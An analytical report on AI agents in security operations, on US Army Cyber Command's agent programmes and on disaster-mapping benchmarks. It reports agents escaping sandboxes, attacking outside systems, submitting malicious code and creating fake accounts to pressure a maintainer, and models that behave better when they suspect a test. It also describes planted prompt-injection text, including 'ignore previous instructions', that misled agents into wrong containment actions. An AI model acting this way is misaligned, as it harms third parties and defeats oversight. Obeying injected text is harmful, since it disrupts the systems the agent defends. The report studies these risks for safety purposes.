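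A correct finding may not lead to the correct action. In one simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an agent acting as analyst worked out which of two network gateways the attacker had compromised. The lead agent had already ordered the other one contained. The analyst agent objected and cited the evidence, but the lead agent refused to change the target, and the final record still listed the wrong gateway as contained.

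### OpenSec: agents with authority to contain

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures this gap by scoring what an agent does and ignoring what it writes. In each simulated incident, an attacker steals a password with a phishing email, uses it, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to copy it out. A second language model plays the attacker within fixed rules. The defending agent has 15 steps in which it can investigate by searching logs and reading emails and alerts, or act by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. The attack continues while the agent investigates.

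Every scenario also contains planted text meant to mislead the agent. Some of it is crude, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Subtler text imitates a security advisory or a log entry. The agent cannot avoid this text because investigating an attack means reading what the attacker wrote.

Barnes published results for four models in January 2026. His February update, *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (jbarnes850, 2026), covers eight models, with 40 incidents each.

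| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containment actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
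| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |

Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also acted against unrelated machines, domains or accounts. GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless billing and personnel sites, apparently because such sites are common targets. The newer Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, checked trusted evidence most often before acting but still took a wrong action in almost every incident, so checking first is evidently not enough to justify an action.

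The percentages for wrong containment are the share of incidents in which an agent took at least one wrong action, not the share of all actions that were wrong. GPT-5.2's figure was 82.5 per cent, but it took about 0.45 wrong actions for every correct one, so the percentage does not support Barnes's remark that such an agent "creates more incidents than it resolves". Every incident also involved a real attack in progress, so OpenSec measures the damage an agent does alongside a justified response, not how often it would act on a false alarm.

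Restraint was also risky. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 incidents, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15. OpenSec's scoring penalises wrong actions but not missed ones, because Barnes wanted to expose overreaction. An organisation that fears data theft more than interruptions might prefer a model that acts hastily, like GPT-5.2, to a more cautious one like Sonnet 4.5.

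The planted text succeeded most often when it looked like ordinary security material, and crude commands rarely worked. Opus 4.6 acted on the planted text in 45 per cent of incidents and Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5 per cent, while the other models did so in 15 to 25 per cent. An attacker who knows that a company uses such an agent for its defence might be able to take an important server offline without breaking into it, by using a convincing fake warning to make the agent disconnect it.

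With 40 incidents per model, these results have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the ranking in the middle of the table is unreliable. The test included no human analysts for comparison, and all the attacks followed much the same path. The settings listed on the OpenSec (2026) leaderboard also put some models at a disadvantage by limiting each reply to 600 tokens and running Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 without the extended reasoning that many users would switch on for such work. Developers have since released stronger models.

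### What practitioners are willing to delegate

The people who run security operations centres make a similar distinction between handling information and making decisions. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all with some experience of language models. Most valued the models for writing incident reports and summarising news of current threats, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

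They worried most about overreliance. Security staff have traditionally complained about false positives, but these practitioners feared that a model would dismiss a real attack and a busy analyst would agree. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A manager expected overreliance to develop gradually, with people skipping more reviews because the model had been right so far, until it was making decisions that nobody had formally assigned to it. Bono's trial supports their concern, since analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed far more attacks.

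A majority wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This is reasonable for an agent that only raises warnings. An agent with authority to contain threats needs to be tuned differently, because the same tendency would lead it to make the kind of unnecessary shutdowns that OpenSec recorded.

The practitioners disagreed about automatic responses. One analyst considered them too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous and said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

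The interviews record opinions, which may lag behind the technology, and mostly concern general-purpose chatbots. Many participants said results were poor because their own organisations could not supply the model with the right data. The researchers recruited people interested in language models, mainly in Western Europe, so security staff in general may be more sceptical. Many participants also felt competition left them little choice but to adopt the models despite their doubts.

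### Limiting what an agent's report can trigger

If a model cannot be relied on to show restraint, conventional software can restrict what its conclusions set in motion. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built such a system. Each agent consists of three files: a list of permitted actions and required report fields, instructions for the investigation, and facts about the local network, such as which services are expected. The agent can search a limited set of records but cannot change anything. It ends by submitting a structured report, which has to meet three conditions:

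1. The report is complete and in the required format.
2. The action it requests is on the permitted list.
3. The target it names appears in the records that the agent retrieved.

The software enforces the first two before it acts. In the current version, the researchers checked the third only afterwards.

Researchers ran 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network, using three models and two agents. One agent looked for the attacker's control channel and the other for data leaving the network. In 13 trials, the system blocked the right connection 26 to 76 seconds after the agent started work. The attack stopped at the first infected machine, and no files left the network. In four trials, the software rejected the agent's final report because it was missing or malformed, and in one the agent found no attack. In these five trials, the attacker infected seven machines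 and stole four files. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two.

Strict reporting rules can let an attack through. In one rejected case, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight well-formed reports during its investigation but did not include one in its last message, so the software did nothing and the attack went ahead. The researchers kept the rule because an earlier report might rest on evidence that the agent later discarded. Rather than doing nothing, a system could send a rejected report to an analyst at once, so that a formatting mistake does not leave the network undefended.

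Narrow actions also help avoid disrupting legitimate traffic. In one trial, legitimate monitoring traffic and the attacker's control traffic used the same outside address but different ports (numbered channels for different kinds of traffic). The agent blocked only the malicious port. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too.

Barbieri and colleagues included no trials without an attack, so they could not measure how often the agents would block something harmless. They also did not test planted instructions like those in OpenSec. The three conditions would limit the damage from such instructions but not prevent it, because a manipulated agent can still submit a correctly formatted request to block the wrong target. That target may well appear in the records, as the wrongly contained gateway did in the team exercise. Whether an action is proportionate depends on what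 the target does for the organisation, which a check of the report's format cannot determine.

### A hospital server and an email

The need for approval depends on how disruptive the action is as well as the chance of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *L* the harm that containment would prevent if it is real, and *C* the disruption that containment causes. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

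Using a single confidence threshold for all actions would be a mistake, because actions differ in how much harm they cause and prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that quarantining an email does 1 unit of harm, because someone waits an hour for a message, and prevents 100 units if the email is a real attack. The agent should act if the probability of an attack exceeds 1 per cent. Isolating a hospital server might do 600 units of harm, because doctors lose access to test results, and prevent 1,000 units if ransomware is spreading. The agent should then act only above 60 per cent. An agent that is 30 per cent sure in both cases should therefore quarantine the email and leave the server connected.

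The harm is also harder to estimate for the server, because it depends on which wards are using the server that night, whether staff can work on paper and whether a backup is running. A security agent usually lacks this information, and a security analyst may lack it too. Approval should therefore come from both someone who knows the clinical consequences and someone who understands the attack.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose rules of this kind, modelled on the way regulators limit self-driving cars to certain roads and conditions. An organisation would specify in advance which actions an agent may take, on which systems, at what times and with what kinds of data. In their example, the agent may isolate a non-production machine by itself, but needs two people's approval for systems that customers use, and can only advise during maintenance. To show why such limits are needed,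 they describe an agent that isolates an important server because it mistakes the mass renaming of files during an approved transfer for ransomware. The proposal has not yet been tested in a working centre.

Other designs divide actions by whether they are reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets its agent take reversible steps, such as isolating an email, but requires human authorisation for permanent ones, such as wiping data. It also tries each action on a copy of the network first, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only server that translates web addresses. Reversibility is a useful test for the email, which an analyst can release with one click, but it is misleading for the hospital server. Reconnecting the server may take seconds, but that does not undo the delay to a patient whose doctor could not see a test result for an hour.

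Ransomware can spread while the hospital looks for someone to approve the agent's action. Kang and colleagues would temporarily let the agent isolate a production system without approval when there are strong and recent signs of ransomware. A hospital could also let the agent take narrower steps immediately, such as blocking one outside connection or disabling one account, while it asks for permission to do more. The email rule also needs a limit. Quarantining 5,000 messages in a minute would shut down the hospital's email, rather than inconvenience one person as quarantining a single message does, so it should need the same approval as isolating a server.

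## AI agents on the US Army's own networks

In the trials of alert triage, agents mostly advised an analyst or fought simulated attacks. In 2026 Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries, deployed agents on a live network. A small unit called Task Force Lexington builds and trains the agents, and the command gives an agent more freedom as its work improves. How safe this is depends on the evidence for each increase in freedom, and the Army has published very little of that evidence.

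### From the sandbox to the live network

The command set up the task force in April 2026 and revealed it in August. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the task force had eight to ten civilian and military staff, who took about 45 days to build and train agents to imitate human workflows. Each agent has a work role from the human cyber force, such as developer, data engineer, host analyst (who looks for intruders on individual computers) or exploitation analyst (who looks for ways into a network). Some agents play the attacker in exercises. The command's agents search the Pentagon's network for intruders every day. The command also has 17 "agentic mission elements".

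By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, as *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, has described in several talks how an agent advances:

1. The task force assigns the agent a work role and a job qualification record, the list of skills that a soldier in the same role has to demonstrate.
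2. The agent trains and then practises in a sandbox, a test environment separate from the live network.
3. It carries out a mission while a person watches.
4. People check the results. If the agent made a mistake, they teach it the correct method and it retrains.
5. Over time, the command lets the agent work inside the Army's part of the Pentagon network.
6. A governance board within the command decides whether the agent may do a particular task unsupervised.

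Eubank said in October that all work was still "human-in-the-loop", according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Two months earlier, he had described people as "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. The difference matters because Ceder also reports that the AI teams check in with their human team daily, which is not the same as getting approval before each action. A daily check-in may be enough for an agent that only searches logs, since it can do little damage in a day, but it would come too late for an agent that disconnects machines.

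The agents' speed also limits how thoroughly people can check their work. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Repeating a tenth of that work by hand would take a colleague about 13 working days. Checking is often quicker than doing the work, but the command must still rely on samples or other software for most of the checking. Eubank gave no error rates for the agent or the officer.

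### The case for agents as novices

The command argues first that its opponents already have such tools. Army officials warn that even low-level attackers use AI to probe networks. In April the Army brought 14 industry executives to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes the scenario as a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which agents help fend off continuous cyberattacks. Eubank concludes, in Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents*, that people alone cannot find and respond to every vulnerability fast enough.

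This is a good argument for faster defence, but it does not show which actions an agent should take alone. The need for speed may justify letting an agent block one connection for ten minutes, but not letting it shut down a logistics server.

The second argument concerns control. Eubank says the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and a "basic" one, with narrow permissions that widen as it learns. This is practical because the Army already knows what a new host analyst should be able to do, who supervises them and which systems they may enter, so it does not need to invent new rules for software.

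But a qualification test for people relies on abilities that nearly every recruit already has. A new analyst about to disconnect a hospital will probably stop and ask someone, even if no instructor has mentioned hospitals. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. An agent may therefore pass every item on the list and still fail in a situation that was left out because it seemed too obvious. It can also repeat its mistake on hundreds of machines in less time than a novice would take to finish with one.

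### Project Griffin

As far as is known, the task force's agents mostly run searches on the live network. The Army wants agents in a separate pilot, Project Griffin, to respond as well, by reading data from its many network sensors and automatically carrying out defensive actions. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists seven kinds of action, from placing temporary firewall blocks to repairing software vulnerabilities.

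Under the requirements, administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence an agent needs before it takes a given level of action. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse commands agents have already triggered. The system must keep a complete record of every action. The Army also worries about attacks on the agents themselves. Wayne Sok, a product manager for defensive cyber warfare, said that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would make matters worse.

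These controls are sensible, but each has a gap. Confidence thresholds work only if the agents' confidence is well calibrated. The kill switch stops only pending actions, so somebody has to notice the problem before the agents act. An undo command restores the connection but can't recover the time lost, as with the hospital server.

More than 100 companies applied. In late October the Army announced two awards, worth $2.6 million combined, to Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The money, a small sum by Pentagon standards, pays for a pilot. Neither the Army nor the companies have released any test results.

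Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army's secretary, says the agents will respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* reports that he thinks human oversight may remain the default in peacetime, but a wave of attacks in wartime may call for a different threshold. This approach resembles switching a Patriot battery to automatic mode as missiles approach, and it has a similar weakness. Agents that had always waited for approval would first act without it during an attack, when a capable enemy is trying hardest to deceive them. The Army would need to practise switching to autonomous operation and back regularly, on a realistic copy of the network.

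### What would justify each new permission

An agent's record mainly shows how well it does the kind of work it has already done. Months of accurate log searches do not show that an agent can be trusted to block connections. The models in OpenSec, for example, recognised real attacks but often took containment action against the wrong targets as well. The governance board would therefore need different evidence for each permission.

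| New permission | What could now go wrong | Evidence the board could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading live network data | An intruder manipulates the agent or uses its access | Trials with planted intrusions and misleading text |
| Recommending a response | A busy analyst approves a harmful step | Comparison with analysts on the same cases, including days without an attack |
| Taking a limited action alone | The agent disrupts legitimate work | A long run of proposed actions, which people judge without seeing the agent's reasons |
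| Acting across many systems | One mistake spreads before anyone can respond | Full rehearsals with a working kill switch and a cap on actions per minute |

The rarer harmful mistakes must be, the longer the run of proposed actions has to be. Suppose an agent proposes 300 firewall blocks and none would have done harm. If its true rate of harmful blocks were 1 in 100, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run (0.99^300). A board that wants 95 per cent confidence can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1 in 100, but not lower ones. In general, *n* cases without a failure rule out rates above about 3 ÷ *n* at that confidence level. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the board would need about 30,000 clean cases, which would take 600 days to collect at 50 proposals a day.

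The command is unlikely to have 600 days under stable conditions. Eubank says that the network of today "will not be the network you see in 90 days", and retraining changes the agent too. If trainers alter an agent every week, each version handles only 350 cases at that pace, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 115. This calculation assumes that cases are independent, which is generous because a single flaw can affect hundreds of similar blocks. The team can recover some of the evidence lost through retraining by keeping old cases and running each new version through them. This would also show whether correcting one mistake has caused another.

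A failure rate of 1 in 100 might be acceptable for temporarily blocking one outside address. The board could then grant that permission after a few weeks and withhold the rest. It would also need a rule for revoking permissions. Eubank has talked about how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", but he has not said publicly what would make the command restore them.

### "None have strayed"

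In October Eubank said that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point" and credited a "tight framework". Nobody outside the government can check this, because the command has not published what it counts as straying, how many actions its agents have taken, or how often people corrected them.

The claim may well be true. These agents have narrow roles, and people have watched them closely for a few months. But good behaviour under tight restrictions is weak evidence about behaviour under loose ones. If the software blocks every forbidden action, an agent that constantly attempts such actions has the same clean record as one that never does. The board would learn more from the number of blocked attempts, as long as the command keeps the logs where the agents cannot alter them.

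The Army could release quarterly totals of actions, corrections and blocked attempts for each type of task without revealing much about the network's weak points. If the command considers even these totals too sensitive, it could show the full records to congressional overseers or an inspector general, who could then say publicly whether the statement is accurate. The definitions behind such figures also matter. For example, the U.S. Army's earlier *Forging the Future* credits a prototype monitoring tool with an "87% success rate in detecting malicious activity". Without the number of false alarms, a reader cannot tell whether the tool would help analysts or wear them out.

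### The allied guidance

On 30 April 2026, the same month the task force began work, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The US National Security Agency's summary names the defence sector among the guidance's intended readers (NSA, 2026). The guidance is advisory, so the Army can depart from it. The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents incrementally, starting with low-risk tasks, to limit their privileges and monitor them rigorously, and to establish explicit accountability and human oversight.

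The command's step-by-step admission of agents, its human checks and its retraining fit this advice well. It is less clear that the Army began with low-risk tasks. Some agents help write situation reports, which is an easy place to start, but four months after the task force's creation, others were already searching the live network and playing attackers in exercises.

Broad access is a risk even when an agent only reads data. The guidance warns that an agent with too much access can make a single compromise more damaging. An agent that hunts for intruders has to read data from many parts of the network, so an enemy who gains control of it could learn where the valuable systems are. Using several agents that each have access to one part of the network would be safer than using one with access to everything, although they might miss an attack that spans several parts.

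Eubank says that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent yet takes on risk by itself. This leaves open which human is responsible. It could be the person who watched the mission, the trainer who corrected the agent, the board that widened its permissions or Eubank himself. The command could settle this by recording, for each permission, which officer approved it, what evidence the officer saw and when the approval expires.

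The agencies also list deceptive behaviour and "specification gaming" (meeting a goal as written while defeating its purpose) among the risks. Teaching an agent after each mistake is a weak remedy for either, because trainers can correct only what they notice. An agent could learn to avoid the mistakes its checkers look for and keep making others.

### When laboratories' agents left their tests

Several incidents in 2026 made such behaviour a practical risk rather than a theoretical one. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises The Intercept's list, which includes agents that broke into Australian government computers, breached the AI company Hugging Face and uploaded malicious software to RubyGems, a public collection of code. An agent also tried to hack the US Education Department. Nobody had told these agents to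 attack anything. DefenseScoop reports that AI companies' agents had escaped the sandboxes meant to contain them, and Sok called the attack on Hugging Face, by an OpenAI model, a "reality check".

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, states that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

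When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Adding a rule to an agent's instructions, or asking it questions about proper conduct, may therefore do little to control what it does during a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear once a model believes its situation is real. Task Force Lexington thus needs to confirm good sandbox results on the live network while keeping permissions narrow.

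The Army's setting differs from these tests in ways that reduce the danger. The British test gave the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, while Eubank's agents have set roles and human observers. He also said in August that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. Less capable models are less likely to find a way out of a sandbox, though they may make more ordinary mistakes.

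The Army's position is also harder because it cannot switch off the network it depends on, the way a laboratory can end a test and delete the environment. Its agents work where skilled adversaries may be trying to mislead them, and some already have attacking roles. Frontier models may not stay excluded, because the command made that choice for its own task force and the companies building Project Griffin may choose differently.

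### ECHOTRIBBLE and the meaning of "neutralize"

Army Cyber Command is also planning agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed documents about a project called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through an adversary's network, find a target and "neutralize" it. According to a question-and-answer document for contractors, the project is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralizing could mean "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

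Public records confirm the outline. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the project's website as saying that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Companies sent in 65 white papers. Five companies presented their ideas in October, and on 8 October the organisers chose one, which they have not named. According to their slides, the organisers planned a prototype for about 23 November, but it is not publicly known whether it has been delivered. Four days after the choice, Eubank gave his assurance that all work is human-in-the-loop. That assurance is compatible with the choice, since ECHOTRIBBLE was not yet in use, but the command was buying a tool that would need a different form of control.

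Markovic (2026), in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, adds that the agents would report back as little as possible and erase themselves afterwards. These requirements are almost the opposite of Project Griffin's.

| | Project Griffin | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | The Army's own network | An adversary's network, and perhaps others on the way |
| Human control | Adjustable thresholds and a kill switch | Triggers that operators set in advance |
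| Reversing a mistake | An undo function | Left to whoever owns the damaged system |
| Record of actions | A complete audit trail | Little contact with the Army, then self-deletion |

Most of the entries in the right-hand column follow from the need for secrecy, because frequent reports would help the enemy find the agent. But secrecy also rules out the safeguards the command says it uses for its defensive agents. Nobody can watch the mission, correct a mistake as it happens or study a full record afterwards, so people have to make almost all their judgements before launch. If a defensive agent blocks the wrong machine, the Army suffers the disruption and can find out why, but the same mistake by an offensive agent may harm a stranger whom the Army cannot identify.

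Critics told The Intercept that this is reckless. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, called a mandate to "neutralize threats" incredibly dangerous, given that AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, said, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" If an adversary were using an American water utility as a base for its operations, he said, an agent might take down the utility along with the enemy's software.

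The Army has not answered these objections directly. Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. It defends agents in general by saying that adversaries already use them and that its own guardrails are deliberate. The first point is an incomplete defence of ECHOTRIBBLE, because an enemy's use of agents is a reason to defend against them but does not by itself show that an attacking agent can be kept to its task. The claim about guardrails cannot be assessed until the Army says what they are.

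A better argument for the project than any the Army has made is that an agent might recognise that it had entered the wrong place and stop. Conventional attack software cannot tell a hospital from a headquarters, and it can also spread far beyond its target, as the Russian military's NotPetya did in 2017 when it moved from Ukraine to companies around the world. However, the British replay counts against relying on an agent to stop, because the model continued to attack after being told that the target was real and uninvolved.

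Ordinary code could limit the agent more firmly by confining it to a list of approved networks and shutting it down after a set time. That would address the risk of an agent wandering, but it would not protect Anderson's water utility, where the enemy's software and the civilian service share the same machines and the utility's network might be on the list. Before launch, someone would have to know that the target and the water supply are connected, and decide whether the target is worth the loss of the water supply.

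## Disaster mapping and relief planning

In the first hours after an earthquake or flood, emergency staff need to know which buildings have collapsed, which roads are open and which hospitals can take patients. An AI agent that helps answer these questions faces no human opponent, unlike the agents on the US Army's networks, and it usually produces a map or a recommendation for someone else to act on. Its mistakes can still lead to deaths, for instance if it sends an ambulance down a road blocked by a landslide.

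### From a satellite image to an ambulance route

Analysts usually begin by comparing satellite or aerial images from before and after the disaster. They may also need radar images, because cloud and darkness hide the ground from ordinary cameras. They plot the damage on maps of roads, homes and public buildings to work out who is cut off. Planners then assign crews and vehicles, and a situation report is written, which goes out of date when the next images arrive.

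*Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces DORA, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for this work. It has 515 tasks from 45 real disasters and gives the agent 108 tools. Experts wrote each task and a sequence of tool calls that solves it.

One task concerns the Noto earthquake in Japan. Wako Kindergarten has collapsed, and the agent has to find the shortest undamaged road from there to the nearest hospital or clinic. The experts' solution goes like this:

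1. An image-recognition model marks the damaged roads in a satellite picture, in which each pixel covers 80 centimetres of ground.
2. A second tool reduces the roads to centrelines.
3. A third tool joins the centrelines into a road graph, a network of junctions and connections that a computer can search.
4. A place search returns the position of the kindergarten and of three candidates: Funaki Clinic, Nakagishi Orthopedic Clinic and Nadogaya Memorial Hospital.
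5. A routing tool looks for an undamaged path to each candidate in turn.
6. The agent compares the lengths and picks the shortest. The answer is Nakagishi Orthopedic Clinic, 696 metres away, with the route saved in a file that mapping software can open.

A dispatcher would need to know more than this. The nearest clinic may have no electricity, and an orthopaedic clinic may be unable to treat a child with internal injuries. A fallen power line is too thin to show up in such an image.

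The scoring is also loose for emergency use. DORA scores a route on its start, end and total length, and allows the length to differ from the reference by up to 20 per cent. Any path of about 557 to 835 metres between the right two places would therefore get full credit, even if it crossed a blocked road.

### What 13 models scored

Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 53.74 per cent, the highest of the 13 language models. The experts' own tool sequences scored 80.48 per cent. Five other models scored within 2.6 percentage points of Gemini, and each model ran only once, so the order of the top six means little. With the images and the question but no tools, Gemini scored 18.55 per cent.

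The experts' sequences scored about 20 points short of 100 per cent because of errors in image reading, even though every tool call was right. Wang and colleagues calculated the reference answers from damage maps that people had drawn by hand, but for the test they ran the same sequences with image-recognition models, which sometimes miss a damaged building or mark an intact one as damaged. The best agent lost a further 27 points by choosing or using the tools badly.

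| Kind of task | Example | Gemini 3 Flash | Experts' sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring damage | Size of the largest damaged building after the Beirut explosion | 54.19% | 71.31% |
| Relating places | Landslide area within 50 metres of a reservoir | 49.00% | 63.19% |
| Planning operations | Hours needed to clear debris with the vehicles in the picture | 59.82% | 83.63% |
| Following changes | Number of buildings under water at a flood's peak | 60.40% | 90.77% |
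| Writing reports | Account of a flood with a chart and the facilities affected | 45.31% | 93.50% |

The larger of the two sources of error depends on the task. In measuring damage, errors in image reading lower the score by 29 points and the agent's errors lower it by another 17, so a better damage detector would help more than a better language model. For reports, a better language model would help more, because the experts' sequences lose fewer than 7 points and the agent loses 48.

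Longer tasks were harder for the agents. The best agent was 7 points behind the experts' sequence on tasks that take two or three tool calls, and 56 points behind on those that take eleven or more. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, point out that the gap grew unevenly, at 7, 22, 19, 34 and 56 points across the five length groups. Length is not the only cause of the gap. Following a flood through several images takes many steps, but they repeat the same few tools, and agents coped fairly well. Reports need many different tools, and one early mistake affects everything after it.

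Tasks that combined several kinds of data were also harder. Gemini scored 59 per cent on tasks that used only ordinary images, 34 per cent when radar was added and 28 per cent when the task also required map layers such as roads and hospitals. The kindergarten task needs map layers, and a flood under heavy cloud would need radar, so the average score overstates how well the agents do some of the work that responders need most.

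All 13 models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger ones, but nobody appears to have published their DORA scores, and an October re-analysis by Angelidis and colleagues still covered only the original 13. The closest recent evidence comes from *GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. It set 40 tasks based on 17 disaster records and accepted any sound method of solving them. OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, Codex, scored 0.879 out of 1. The two scales are not comparable, but the result suggests that DORA's figures understate what current agents can do.

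### The right tools with the wrong inputs

Wang and colleagues also sorted the agents' errors by cause. The table lists the six most common, with invented examples of how each might spoil the kindergarten task.

| Error | Share of errors | Possible effect on the kindergarten task |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a tool the wrong earlier result | 38.5% | The routing tool searches a network that still contains the damaged roads |
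| Using outdated damage codes | 14.3% | The agent asks for "class 3" damage after another tool has reduced the map to two classes |
| Leaving out a spatial tool | 12.8% | The agent never overlays the damage on the roads |
| Using pixels where lines or shapes are needed | 9.1% | The agent tries to find a route in an image that has no connected roads |
| Misunderstanding a damage term | 6.0% | The agent avoids destroyed roads but not partly damaged ones |
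| Looking for the wrong kind of hazard | 3.5% | The agent runs a flood detector on an earthquake scene |

An experiment confirms that choosing the tools is only part of the difficulty. As a hint, Wang and colleagues gave three models the experts' tools in the correct order, but the models still had to fill in inputs such as file names, damage classes and pixel sizes. Exact matches with the experts' order rose by 26 to 29 points, but final scores rose by only 1.08 to 4.40 points.

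Even with the hints, the models' inputs matched the experts' only about half the time. Some of these mismatches may have been harmless, since a task can have several valid solutions, but many evidently were not. An agent can correctly plan to extract centrelines, build a graph and search for a path, but still build the graph from the wrong map. The later tools then run without an error message and return a normal-looking route.

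Whether agents more often choose the wrong tool or give a tool the wrong inputs depends on the tools available. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing plans for 233 tasks with 26 tools. Many of the tools were easy to confuse, such as one detector for objects in fog and another for objects in low light. Under four of the five prompting methods, the first mistake was a wrong tool in 50 to 58 per cent of failed plans, and wrong inputs were the second most common. An emergency service could avoid some of these errors with little effort by giving its agent fewer and more distinct tools.

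### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a three-step job correctly 86 per cent of the time (0.95^3) and an eleven-step job 57 per cent of the time (0.95^11), if the steps are independent and nothing corrects an error. A tool that looks dependable in a short demonstration can therefore fail on almost half of eleven-step jobs.

On DisasterBench, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, produced an exactly correct plan for 73.39 per cent of tasks. It was almost perfect on one-step plans but got only 53 to 61 per cent of four-step plans right. If it were right 98 per cent of the time on each of four independent steps, it would get 92 per cent of these plans right. The much lower result suggests that connecting the steps is harder than carrying out any one of them, so a buyer cannot estimate an agent's reliability by testing its tools separately.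 Part of the drop may come from the strict marking, which rejects any plan that differs from the reference, since longer plans have more places to differ.

Checks between steps can make the whole task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a check after each of the eleven steps catches four errors in five and never rejects a correct result, and each rejected step is retried once. The chance of getting a step right rises from 95 to 98.8 per cent, and the chance of getting all eleven right rises from 57 to 88 per cent. If the check catches only one error in five, the chance of getting all eleven right is 63 per cent.

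A useful check needs information that the agent did not make up or assume. Ordinary software can confirm that an image was taken after the earthquake, that it covers the whole town, that two maps use the same coordinate system and that the routing tool received a road network with the damaged roads removed. It can't detect that the image-recognition model labelled a shadow as a landslide. Catching that error requires a second image, a traffic camera or a phone call to someone on the street.

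Asking the same model to review its own work helps less. In DORA, a method in which the model criticises its attempt and tries again raised one model's score by 1.57 points and doubled the time per task. Angelidis and colleagues describe a larger effect in UnivEARTH, a test of yes-or-no questions about satellite data. After two rounds of self-correction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers rose from 40.0 to 64.5 per cent of the total, and its wrong answers from 15.7 to 26.0 per cent. The model answered many questions it had previously failed to answer, but its answers were no more reliable than before. This would be progress in a quiz, but a rescue team might prefer having no map to having a wrong one.

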